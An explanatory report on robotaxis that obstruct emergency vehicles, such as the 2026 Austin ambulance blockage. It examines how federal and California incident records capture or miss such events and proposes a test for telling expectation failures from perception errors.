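# What automated vehicle incident records show about broken social expectations

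## Automated driving and what people expect of a driver

An automated vehicle is a car or truck that can drive itself, within limits, without a person steering or watching the road. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, a car for hire that usually has nobody in the driver's seat. Public discussion of these vehicles is mostly about crashes, but a driverless car can also obstruct people who need the road without hitting anything. A well-documented example occurred in Austin, Texas, in 2026.

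Around 2 a.m. on March 1, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 near a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. The first emergency call came at 1:58. About eight minutes later, a robotaxi stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route. The Austin Chronicle reported this from an emergency medical commander's testimony to a city committee. The car belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet. According to Waymo's explanation, which The Dallas Express relayed from a local television station, the car was on its way to a rider when its software identified a blocked road and began a U-turn, during which the car briefly yielded to another ambulance. Accounts differ on what happened next. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a police officer got in and drove the car into a parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi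 blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) describes the officer talking to the company through the car's speaker before the car drove off.

City officials said the delay did not significantly affect patient care. The case still matters because, if Waymo's account is right, the car detected an ambulance and responded to it in a way that contributed to the obstruction.

### What the system does

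The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineers' association that writes many vehicle standards. The document defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, planning maneuvers and signaling to others, but not choosing the destination. The document sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means the system drives within set limits and handles its own failures without a human on standby in the vehicle.

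Engineers usually describe the software as four stages. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of things in the scene, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "ambulance" or "cyclist". Prediction estimates where each one will go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning picks the vehicle's own path and speed using those estimates, the map, the traffic rules and the destination. Control converts the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration.

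An error in an early stage affects the later ones, since a planner cannot make room for an ambulance that perception has missed. Planning can also fail when the earlier stages work. A vehicle can label the ambulance correctly and predict that it will keep coming straight, but still plan a stop that blocks its way. In practice, the stages are less distinct than this. SAE International has no separate entry for prediction and groups detection, classification and "response preparation" under monitoring. Some developers now train a single neural network across several stages, which makes it harder to tell where a mistake arose.

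In *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, Landolfi and Dragan (2018) listed several ways an automated car can fail besides faulty perception. It may have a wrong model of vehicle motion, not know obscure traffic rules, or interpret the rules it does know too conservatively. One of their examples was a car that does not know it should pull over when an ambulance races by. They proposed that the car take cues from nearby human drivers, reasoning that if they all behave in one way, the car probably should too. This requires human drivers to copy, and a queue of robotaxis has none.

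Every Level 4 system has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. These may include limits on place, weather, time of day or type of road. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A city robotaxi has a far wider domain, but a shooting or a burst water main can transform a street in minutes while it remains within the area where the robotaxi is designed to drive. Under the SAE definitions, the system itself must determine when such a temporary change means that normal driving must end.

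At Level 3, a person stays ready to take over driving. In an example from SAE International, emergency crews reroute traffic after a serious crash, so the system issues a request to take over and the person drives. A robotaxi has no such person on board, but it has two other resources.

One is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that the system brings the vehicle to when a trip cannot or should not continue. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft regulation from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, has nearly the same wording. The vehicle may leave the active lanes before stopping, or it may stop in its current path. "Risk" here means the risk of a crash. Neither definition covers what the stopped vehicle might be blocking, and a stop that fully meets both can itself cause harm.

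The other is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice when it cannot manage a situation. Suppose a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The assistant does not steer or brake. SAE International treats a person who does so from a distance as a remote driver, which is a separate role. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, describes the same arrangement and says that circumstances beyond the system's design capabilities trigger a request.

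Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reasoned in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that because the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation, frequent calls for help are a matter of cost, and the danger is a vehicle that fails to call when it should. This division of responsibility is less clear in practice because the remote assistant's advice can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin after a remote assistant incorrectly told it that it could, according to a preliminary federal report that The Texas Tribune described.

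### How much driving this amounts to

Waymo, the leading American operator, had its busiest month yet in California in September 2026. It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The company had 4,000 vehicles in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas. These figures exclude the automated cars that Tesla, Zoox and others have on the road.

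El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives a total of 50 million autonomous miles a quarter. At that volume, a fault that appears once in a million miles will appear about fifty times a quarter, or roughly four times a week. Nearly half the miles in Hubbard's figures carry no passenger. This matters for obstruction because when a car stops in the wrong place on one of those trips, an officer who walks up to it finds nobody inside.

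### Where expectations come from

A social expectation is what other people reasonably count on a driver to do in a situation. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) includes this idea in its definition of socially compliant driving, which requires a vehicle to behave predictably and meet the expectations of those around it in close interactions such as merges, roundabouts and intersections without signals. An expectation failure is an incident in which a vehicle breaks such an expectation and which better object detection alone would not have prevented. A perception error is a failure to detect, locate or correctly identify something in the scene. These definitions alone are not enough to tell the two apart in a real incident.

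People's expectations of a driver come mainly from written traffic law, directions from authorized people, and informal custom. Written law is the easiest to program because it exists in advance and applies to everyone in the jurisdiction. Directions from a police officer, a firefighter or a road worker with a flag are given on the spot, and they can override the sign or light recorded on the map. SAE International gives the example of an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. The announcement is another condition for the automated system to sense, and the system is still doing the driving, so the officer does not become a remote driver. Informal custom includes leaving a gap at a driveway in a traffic jam, or pulling over to the curb on a narrow street so that an oncoming car can pass.

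The same night in Austin shows how these can conflict. Minutes after the blockage on Nueces Street, firefighters reported four or five Waymo cars lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters were using hand signals to direct the cars southbound. Under the written rule for a red light, a driver would stay put, while the hand signals meant go. By custom, a driver with an ambulance stuck behind opens a gap by any safe means, even if that puts a wheel on the curb. Most human drivers would quickly decide to follow the officer, since they know that an officer's directions override a traffic light.

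The cars did not move for several minutes, until responders reached Waymo's remote assistance. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told the committee that automated vehicles were "complying more with traffic signals" than with officers. That probably doesn't fully explain what happened at Guadalupe, because the light went through several cycles while the cars stood there. A car that was only obeying the signal should have left on the first green, unless something else held it.

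Expectations also conflict in calmer conditions. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports that experts wanted automated vehicles to follow traffic rules as a duty to society. It also reports a wish for the vehicles to avoid disrupting traffic by being too cautious.

### Drivership

If expectations of drivers come from several sources and sometimes conflict, a list of rules will not be enough to define good driving. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025) proposes a more general account, called Drivership. Four of the paper's seven authors, Laura Fraade-Blanar, Francesca Favarò, Johan Engström and Trent Victor, work for Waymo. The others, Melissa Cefkin, Ryan Best and John Lee, are at universities. Waymo has an interest in how people come to define good driving, so the details of the account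 deserve a close reading.

Its opening case, from 1899, predates American traffic codes. A car struck and killed Henry Bliss as he got off a streetcar in New York. The city had no traffic code until 1903, so the driver seems to have broken no traffic law. But one can ask whether the driver should have foreseen that passengers might step out, and slowed before entering the narrow space between the streetcar and a parked truck. The question makes sense because people had expectations of drivers before any traffic code existed.

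Drivership is driving that aligns with what society expects of drivers, and most of the paper is about which expectations count. It uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what people will do, and normative expectations, which are beliefs about what people ought to do. Everyone expects some drivers to speed, for example, but the norm is still to drive at a safe speed. The paper adds a third type, "furtherance" expectations, about what drivers could do to improve the road system. After a minor freeway collision, for instance, the norm may be to pull onto the shoulder, while researchers and police may think it safer for both cars to leave at the next exit if they can.

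Drivership rests on normative expectations that society broadly shares and that drivers can feasibly meet. For example, no one can fairly expect a car traveling at 60 miles an hour to stop within 75 feet, because current technology does not allow it. Stopping within 125 feet is feasible, and a car that needs 175 feet falls short of the norm.

The account applies to both human and automated drivers because it starts from what road users owe one another. Everyone on the road is vulnerable to everyone else's conduct, and most people change roles constantly, from driver to pedestrian to passenger, often within a day. The account draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that the right principles are those no one could reasonably reject. A person at a crosswalk has the same claim on an approaching car whether or not anyone is at the wheel. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues allow that expectations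 may apply differently to human and automated drivers, and they leave open how much.

Traffic law is an important part of this scheme, but not all of it. The paper borrows a division of road rules into four layers: what is physically possible, what the law requires, what official guidance advises, and what people tend to do. No layer is specifically for an officer's directions, but the paper warns that hard-coding perfect compliance with each rule may neglect emergencies in which breaking a rule preserves safety, as well as cases in which an officer orders a driver to break one.

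The Nueces Street case is harder to classify. Drivership covers "safety-centric" behavior, which directly affects the chance of an injury, and "socially-aware" behavior, which is less directly linked to harm. A purely social lapse may not, on its own, indicate a safety concern. A car blocking an ambulance may endanger no one nearby, but the delay could injure a patient some streets away, whom the car's sensors cannot detect. Under a strict reading of the distinction, this is a lapse of social awareness, though an ambulance crew would surely call it a safety failure.

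The paper's measuring tools have a similar gap. It discusses two models of driver behavior at some length. One represents how an unimpaired, attentive human would respond to an impending collision, and the other estimates how much a vehicle's maneuvers surprise the people around it. Neither was built to detect when a stopped car is blocking road that someone else urgently needs.

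## How incidents enter the public record, and which ones do not

Regulators designed most public records of automated driving mainly around collisions, so a robotaxi that holds up a fire engine for two minutes without touching it may leave hardly any official trace. Drivership's measuring tools have the same gap. The federal reporting rules changed in June 2025 and California's changed in April 2026, and much of the published research uses forms that companies no longer file.

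### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies to report certain crashes under a Standing General Order. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16 of that year. It applies when the automated system was active at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It also covers an automated vehicle that hits nothing itself but contributes to someone else's impact. For example, if a fire engine swerves around a stopped robotaxi and does $5,000 of damage to a parked car, the robotaxi's operator must report the crash.

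The company that makes or operates the system writes the report. It must file within five days of learning of the crash if someone died or went to a hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an air bag deployed, or if a vehicle needed towing. For less serious crashes, the deadline is the 15th of the following month. NHTSA described these deadlines as current in a May 2026 notice. A company can learn of a crash from any source, including a news story, and the reporting period starts even if the company has not verified the facts.

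The earlier deadlines were much tighter. The first report was due within one day and an update within ten, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a law firm's guide. The 2025 amendment also added a damage threshold. A minor crash with no more than $1,000 of expected damage now needs a report only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or was the striking vehicle. This excludes minor crashes in which a human driver rear-ends a robotaxi that stopped unexpectedly. Such crashes were one of the few ways an unexpected stop could enter the federal data. Rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the automated vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022, according to a study cited in the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background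 paper for a legislative hearing.

The federal form has fields for the vehicle, the severity of the crash, the damage, the vehicle's movement beforehand, whether the automated system was engaged, and a written narrative. A company can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the system's version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. The last two are probably the most useful for telling an expectation failure from a perception error. A coded field can show that the car was stationary, but the reason it stopped, if recorded, will usually be in the narrative.

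The data also need cleaning. NHTSA acknowledges that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes labeled driver assistance as full automation, or the reverse. One crash can have several reports, because companies file updates and more than one company may be responsible for the same vehicle.

### California's crash reports

California, where much of the testing takes place, has its own records, and for years the main one was form OL 316. Under the old rule, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.48*, a manufacturer testing automated vehicles had 10 days to report any collision that damaged property or caused injury or death. The manufacturer wrote the report itself, identifying the people involved and describing how the collision happened.

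In *AVOID*, Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023) merged these forms with the federal reports into a public dataset of crashes up to March 2023. They extracted details from the forms such as driving mode, each party's movement, weather, lighting and the narrative. They had to check the results by hand for missing and duplicate entries. Many of the crash reports did not include severity, and parts of some of the state's published forms were masked.

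California has now replaced this form with the federal one. On April 28, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which require companies to send it the full federal report by the federal deadlines. Article 3.7 covers vehicles under test, and Article 3.8 covers those in commercial service, which the old reporting rule did not cover. The federal order expires in April 2028, but California will keep the order's June 2025 requirements even if the federal government rescinds them.

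The DMV may also demand camera footage, sensor status and the system's steering and braking commands from the 30 seconds before a collision. This evidence could show whether a car detected something and then responded badly, but the public is unlikely to see much of it. Companies must also supply a redacted copy of what they submit, with reasons for the redactions, and this is the version that may be open to a public records request. Hawkins reported in *Waymo sues California DMV to keep driverless crash data under wraps* that Waymo sued the DMV in 2022 to block a request for records about its driverless permit.

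Both the federal and state reports depend on the candor of the company whose vehicle was in the crash. In 2023, the DMV took away the permit of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after claims that the company had misrepresented a serious crash.

### Disengagement counts

A disengagement occurs when the system or a human switches off automated driving during a test. Until 2026, California required every company with a testing permit to report its disengagements and their causes each year. The reports covered cases where the technology failed or where the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists and companies often ranked developers by miles driven per disengagement, but this is a poor measure of how well a car drives.

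Disengagement counts depend on each company's judgment. Suppose one company tells its test drivers to take over whenever a delivery truck blocks the lane, while another tells them to wait and see what the car does. The first will report more disengagements even if the cars are identical. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* cites the overreporting of "routine, non-safety deactivations" as a reason for abandoning the count. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* adds that stakeholders had pressed for the change, partly because the reports could be burdensome.

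The count also missed most robotaxi trips, because companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly paper. By comparison, the last annual report covered 9 million test miles from December 2024 through November 2025, and the DMV released it on February 20, 2026, as it announced in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). An event on the first day of that period therefore took almost 15 months to appear.

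Nearly half of those 9 million test miles had no test driver on board. The definition of disengagement did cover driverless cars when safety required someone to deactivate the technology. But a driverless car stuck in an intersection usually waits there with its automated system still on. Nobody is in the seat to take over, so there may be no disengagement to count.

The best-known study of these reports is Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), *Exploring the Who, What, When, Where, and Why of Automated Vehicle Disengagements*. It examined 159,840 disengagements by prototypes over about 3.7 million miles from 2014 to 2018, or roughly one every 23 miles. It sorted them into categories that included perception, planning, control, hardware and software, and the surroundings or other road users. Disengagements on ordinary streets were more likely than those on freeways to be initiated by the human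 rather than the system. The planning category is the closest to an expectation failure, though it would also include ordinary planning bugs that did not surprise anyone outside the car. Data from prototypes of that period is a poor guide to today's robotaxis.

California has replaced disengagement reports with monthly reports of "system failures" from companies testing with a driver. A company must report each time the test driver took over because of a malfunction that prevented the system from driving reliably. The new count should contain less noise, but it may also exclude expectation failures. For example, a test driver might grab the wheel because the car is about to stop across a fire station's driveway, even though every component is working as designed. This was arguably a disengagement for safety under the old rule, but the company could now reasonably conclude that it has no malfunction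 to report.

Companies testing vehicles must also report hard braking, but only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour. Braking counts as hard if the vehicle slows by at least 3 meters per second and decelerates at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. The report includes the type of object that the system perceived when it braked, with "no recognized object" among the options. This field is unusually helpful because it separates braking for a recognized object from braking without one. Robotaxis in commercial service are exempt, and the speed-limit rule excludes most narrow city streets.

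### Immobilizations and police notices

The new report on immobilizations is the most important change for obstruction. Before 2026, the DMV knew of these incidents only through social media and the news, according to the California Assembly paper. Companies must now report them monthly for driverless tests and quarterly for commercial service. The first quarterly deadline was September 30, 2026, so this record is still new.

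California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilization Reporting Template* has columns for the time, the coordinates, the length of the stop and efforts to move the car. It also has a narrative field and codes for blocking an emergency vehicle, fire station or police station, interfering with an active emergency, stopping on rail tracks, and being one of several stuck vehicles. No earlier state form had comparable fields.

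An immobilization is a stop in an active travel lane when the driverless vehicle cannot continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. A car that blocks a street for ten minutes and then leaves by itself does not seem to meet this definition. Neither does one that leaves after advice from a remote assistant, since advice is not driving. But the form makes this second exclusion less clear, because it lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways a car may have left the lane. Companies could therefore count such cases differently, as they did with disengagements.

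During the San Francisco power outage of December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The Assembly paper gives the outage as an example of immobilization, but also notes that the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. On a strict reading, many of the 1,593 stops would therefore probably not count as immobilizations.

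Since July 1, 2026, a California police officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law has also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The notice records the alleged violation, the license plate, the date, time and place, and confirmation that the automated system was on. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The rules set no specific penalty for the violation. This is the only one of the state records in which somebody outside the company writes the first account, but the officer has to see a violation, so conduct that is lawful but baffling is left out.

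### Recall filings

Federal law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. The recall filing describes the defect, the number of vehicles affected, the events that led to the manufacturer's decision and the remedy. NHTSA publishes the filing, which is often the most detailed public explanation of a failure.

In 2021, a test car belonging to the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The California Assembly paper quotes an account, based on the recall, that traces the crash to tiny rounding errors, which a diagnostic check could mistake for a mismatch in the car's location. The automated system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The recall covered three vehicles.

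Few incidents lead to a defect investigation. A single obstruction rarely shows that a whole fleet has a defect, and the manufacturer may disagree with the regulator about whether a social lapse is a safety problem. NHTSA's order explicitly leaves the agency free to open a defect investigation over incidents without a crash, but someone has to bring those incidents to its attention another way, because the crash reports will not include them.

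### City logs, news and video

Cities and fire departments often learn of obstructions first. Their records begin with a 911 call, a dispatcher's note or a firefighter's report written after the emergency. These records may include details a company would not know, such as which call the crew was answering and how it got past. But they have no common form or publication schedule. Outsiders tend to see them when a city presents them at a hearing, attaches them to a complaint or answers a records request.

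In a January 2023 letter to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, San Francisco's transportation authority used 911 calls about stopped driverless cars to argue against Waymo's expansion. Some of the stops had lasted minutes and others hours. The authority believed it had heard of only a fraction of them, since most of the reports concerned late-night hours, when few people were around to notice, and many witnesses would not think to call 911. It also said the reported stops clustered downtown and on streets with buses and bicycle routes. This may show where the cars did the most harm, but it could also reflect where they drove most and where people were likely to see them. Because the authority opposed the expansion, it had a reason to emphasize the first interpretation.

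The commission also collects quarterly reports from companies. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, an independent display of the data, lists Waymo's rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 13.0 complaints and 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips. Some of those complaints could be about blocked streets, but the total doesn't show whether any are.

Emergency workers may also be more guarded in public than in private. *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, an April 2026 article, describes comments at a private meeting as blunter than what officials had generally said in public. One reason may be that local departments in California and Texas have little formal power over the companies and can generally only request changes.

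News coverage has a different bias. Zheng and colleagues collected 52 news reports of crashes, mostly of vehicles with driver assistance, and found that 43.8 percent involved a death or an incapacitating injury. They attributed this to the media's preference for severe accidents. A robotaxi that delayed an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin made the news, but a similar delay for a patient with a broken wrist probably would not.

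Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA safety adviser, has pointed out that public video now supplies near misses, while federal reports supply crashes. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a 2026 CNN investigation of Waymo that drew attention to close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and to disrupted emergency responses. Public video can appear within hours, without a company narrative. But bystanders tend to film in busy places and when a car does something striking, and they usually start after it has stopped. A video may show a robotaxi facing a fire engine, but not whether the car's software had labeled the fire engine correctly. Clips also can't show how often incidents happen, because people don't film uneventful trips.

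A bystander's video can lead to better evidence. Under California's new rules, the DMV may request information about an incident after a credible report from the public, including one on a publicly accessible platform. It can ask the company for the contributing factors, video and software version. The company's response could answer questions the bystander's video left open, although the public may get only a redacted copy.

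### Following one blocked fire engine

Suppose a robotaxi in commercial service in San Francisco stops in front of a fire engine on a narrow street with a 25-mile-an-hour limit. The fire engine waits for two minutes before a remote assistant advises the robotaxi to pull forward, which it does. There is no collision, and no vehicle needs towing.

| Record | Does the event appear? | What would change the answer |
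|---|---|---|
| Federal crash report | No | An impact that the robotaxi caused or contributed to |
| California crash report | No | The same kind of impact |
| California disengagement report, until 2026 | No | A testing permit, and a deactivation for safety |
| California system failure report | No | A person in the driver's seat who takes over after a malfunction |
| California braking report | No | Hard braking during a test on a faster road |
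| California immobilization report | Probably not | A person having to retrieve or drive the car |
| Police notice of noncompliance | Only if an officer sees a violation and writes it up | |
| Recall filing | Not by itself | A finding that the behavior is a safety defect |
| City or fire department log | Only if a dispatcher or the crew records it | |
| News or bystander video | Only if someone films it or tells a reporter | |

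The immobilization row is the most sensitive to small differences in what happened. The two accounts of the Nueces Street blockage in Austin differ on whether a police officer drove the car away or it drove off by itself. Under California's 2026 rules, the officer moving the car would have led to an immobilization report with the code for blocking an emergency vehicle. If the car drove off by itself, there might have been no report, even though it would have obstructed the ambulance just the same.

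Slight contact can also put an incident on the public record. In March 2026, a Waymo car and a first responder's vehicle collided in San Francisco, on a street where emergency vehicles had stopped on both sides. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the federal filing, lists the Waymo's speed as zero and records property damage but no injuries. Because the vehicles touched, the public has a narrative of the incident, which begins with the Waymo approaching at low speed and moving to the right. The day and street names are blacked out, so anyone trying to find the incident in the fire department's log has only the month, the city and the time, 8:56 p.m., to search by.

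## Telling an expectation failure from a perception error

Incident records seldom show whether a robotaxi that stopped in front of a fire engine failed to detect it or recognized it and stopped anyway. Better sensors could prevent the stop only if the car had failed to detect the fire engine.

### A working test

The following test is a working rule for reading public records and has no official standing. An incident is an expectation failure if the vehicle would still have acted wrongly had it detected and correctly identified every object in the scene. If it would not have, the incident is a perception error. If there is too little evidence to tell, the incident is undetermined.

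"Acted wrongly" means that the vehicle broke a social expectation, whether or not it broke a law. "Correctly identified" means that the system got each object's type, position, size and speed right. It doesn't cover predicting what the object will do next or working out how a driver is supposed to respond. A car that correctly identifies an ambulance but wrongly predicts that it will turn off at the corner has made no perception error under this test.

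Breakdowns have to be set aside first. In 2021, rounding errors shut down the driving system in Pony.ai's test car, and the car hit a road divider. Perfect detection would not have prevented this, so judging the crash by detection alone would misclassify it as an expectation failure. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates faults, such as a software deadlock, from functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. In the more than 2,500 California disengagements it covers from 2021, insufficiencies were about five times as common a cause as faults, so setting faults aside still leaves most of the record.

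Three invented reports show how the test works. Here is one that a company might file about a narrow street:

> The vehicle was traveling east at 14 mph with cars parked along both curbs. The system detected an oncoming fire engine at 90 meters and classified it as an emergency vehicle with lights and siren on. The vehicle stopped in its lane beside a parked van, 12 meters short of a driveway the system had marked as clear. The fire engine waited 70 seconds.

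Other people count on a driver to clear a path for a fire engine, and this car blocked one. The system had detected the fire engine, its lights and siren, and the empty driveway. This is an expectation failure, because the car would still have stopped beside the van even with perfect detection. If the system had mistaken the driveway for a wall, it might have had nowhere to go, and the failure could have been a perception error instead.

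A report about a stop in traffic might look like this:

The vehicle was traveling at 22 mph when it braked to a stop in the travel lane because its system had classified steam from a utility cover as a solid object. It stayed there for 48 seconds with a city bus behind it. Earlier in the trip, the system had correctly classified two other plumes of steam, and the vehicle had driven through them.

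This is a perception error, because if the system had identified the steam, the car would very likely have kept going, as it had twice that day. The bus passengers would probably have called it a social failure, since the car stopped abruptly for no visible reason. Without the last sentence of the report, this classification would be much less certain, because the developer might have programmed the car to stop for steam as well.

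The last invented report is a police officer's notice:

> The vehicle, with no one on board, passed a stopped school bus at 9 mph while the bus had its stop arm extended. There was no contact and no injury. The automated system was on.

The car broke an expectation and a law. The officer could see the stop arm but not how the car's software had labeled it. A tree might have hidden the arm from the sensors, or the system might have identified it and gone ahead regardless. Assuming that the sensors detected the arm because it is bright red and on the side of a bus would be a guess. Whether this was an expectation failure or a perception error is undetermined until someone obtains the system's log. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car passed an extended stop arm, to examine both how the system performed around stopped buses and how Waymo had designed it to comply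 with the law.

Real cases are usually less clear. The best-known candidate for a perception error is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recounts that the system repeatedly misclassified her and her bicycle and failed to brake in time. A correct label would probably have led to earlier braking, which makes this a perception error. However, emergency braking was also off and the safety driver was not paying attention. The test doesn't cover the part that people and the company played, because it classifies only the automated system's part in a crash.

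The test also relies on a counterfactual that outsiders can rarely check. Researchers can come closer when they control the experiment. *VLAN* (2026) tested how well vision-language models, which process images and text, find a way around obstacles. For each attempt, it recorded whether the model named the obstacle correctly and whether its planned movement succeeded. It classed a correct name with a failed movement as a "pure planning failure", the nearest measured equivalent of an expectation failure. For the two models that moved least successfully, most failures (63.4 and 61.4 percent) combined a wrong name with a failed movement. This does not prove that the wrong name caused the failed movement, since a model that had named the obstacle correctly might still have hit it. The figures therefore give only an upper limit on the share of failures that perception errors caused.

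### How other schemes sort causes

The distinction between errors in seeing and errors in deciding is older than automated driving. In the 1990s, federal researchers read 1,183 reports of crashes involving human drivers. They attributed 44 percent to recognition errors, such as looking without seeing, and 23 percent to decision errors, such as trying to beat a traffic signal. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, modeled their typology of causes for the US Department of Transportation on that work.

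The researchers used California's disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023, almost 14,800 in total. The state had supplied no list of causes, so each report had only a free-text description. Many of these were stock phrases, with 238 distinct descriptions in 2022 and 304 in 2023. The researchers read each distinct description, assigned it to a category and a more specific attribute, and counted how many reports used it. They identified 38 attributes in seven categories.

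| Category | Typical contents | 2022 | 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | Map does not match the road | 11% | 6% | 9% |
| Perception | Object or traffic light detected inaccurately | 21% | 12% | 17% |
| Prediction | Wrong estimate of what another road user will do | 19% | 31% | 24% |
| Planning | Poor path, or failure to yield | 30% | 9% | 21% |
| Control | Trouble with lane keeping, braking or speed | 6% | 17% | 11% |
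| System | Hardware or software issue | 11% | 24% | 17% |
| Outside the system | Another driver's illegal maneuver, construction | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Prediction and planning together account for 45 percent of disengagements, but not all of these were expectation failures, because both categories include ordinary errors that nobody outside the car would have noticed. The shares also depend heavily on who filed. Apple submitted 73 percent of the reports in 2022 and 49 percent in 2023, so a change in one company's wording could shift the totals for the whole state. In 2023, Motional attributed 95 percent of its disengagements to the system category, while about half of Waymo's were control issues. Some of this may reflect real differences between the cars, but test drivers wrote their descriptions in response to prompts from their own companies, and the prompts varied widely.

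The results contain almost nothing about social conduct. Khan and colleagues started from a list of driving functions that included communicating and interacting with other road users, but they dropped that category because the descriptions contained too little about it. An earlier classification of disengagements, by Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, had an entry for emergency vehicles. The department's typology has none, because the newer descriptions did not clearly mention them. The closest remaining attribute is failure to yield or give priority to another road user, which fell from 12 percent of known reports in 2022 to 1 percent in 2023. This drop is weak evidence of a change in conduct on the road, because the filers and their wording also changed a lot.

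*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Reed, 2022) describes a different kind of scheme, which Britain's Department for Transport commissioned from TRL, a transport research organization. Reed designed it for low-speed automated vehicles such as shuttles. It first sorts events into seven types, from collisions and near-collisions to violations of road rules. It then classes the automated system's errors as perception, decision or action errors, using three questions. Did the system detect all the information it needed in time? If so, did it process that information correctly and propose suitable actions? If so, did the vehicle carry them out correctly?

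Reed's second question resembles the working test. He notes that a system may have "perfect perception" of the road and still choose the wrong action because of a programming error or a badly trained algorithm. But his idea of perception is much broader. It includes an out-of-date map, which Khan and colleagues would put under localization, and a misjudgment of where something will move next, which they would put under prediction. In one of Reed's cases, an automated shuttle in Utah made an unnecessary emergency stop in 2019, and a passenger fell and cut their face. Reed says such a false alarm can come from wrongly predicting a pedestrian's movement, wrongly deciding to brake, or brakes that respond unexpectedly, so we can tell little about the cause from the stop alone.

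The event types are less helpful for obstruction. Stopping on a rail crossing is a safety-relevant violation, and stopping in a junction that drivers must keep clear is an ordinary rule violation. A robotaxi that holds up an ambulance on an open street would probably come near the bottom of the list, and if it broke no road rule, it might not fit any of the types.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on these events. The survey includes a table of 11 incidents or patterns of incidents, taken from news reports, a legislative hearing and city filings. Each entry has a suggested improvement and is classified as a failure of perception, planning or control, or a pair of these. Most entries concern robotaxis, though one is a delivery robot that blocked a fire truck. Seven of the 11 have two failure types, which is realistic but makes the table a poor basis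 for counting causes.

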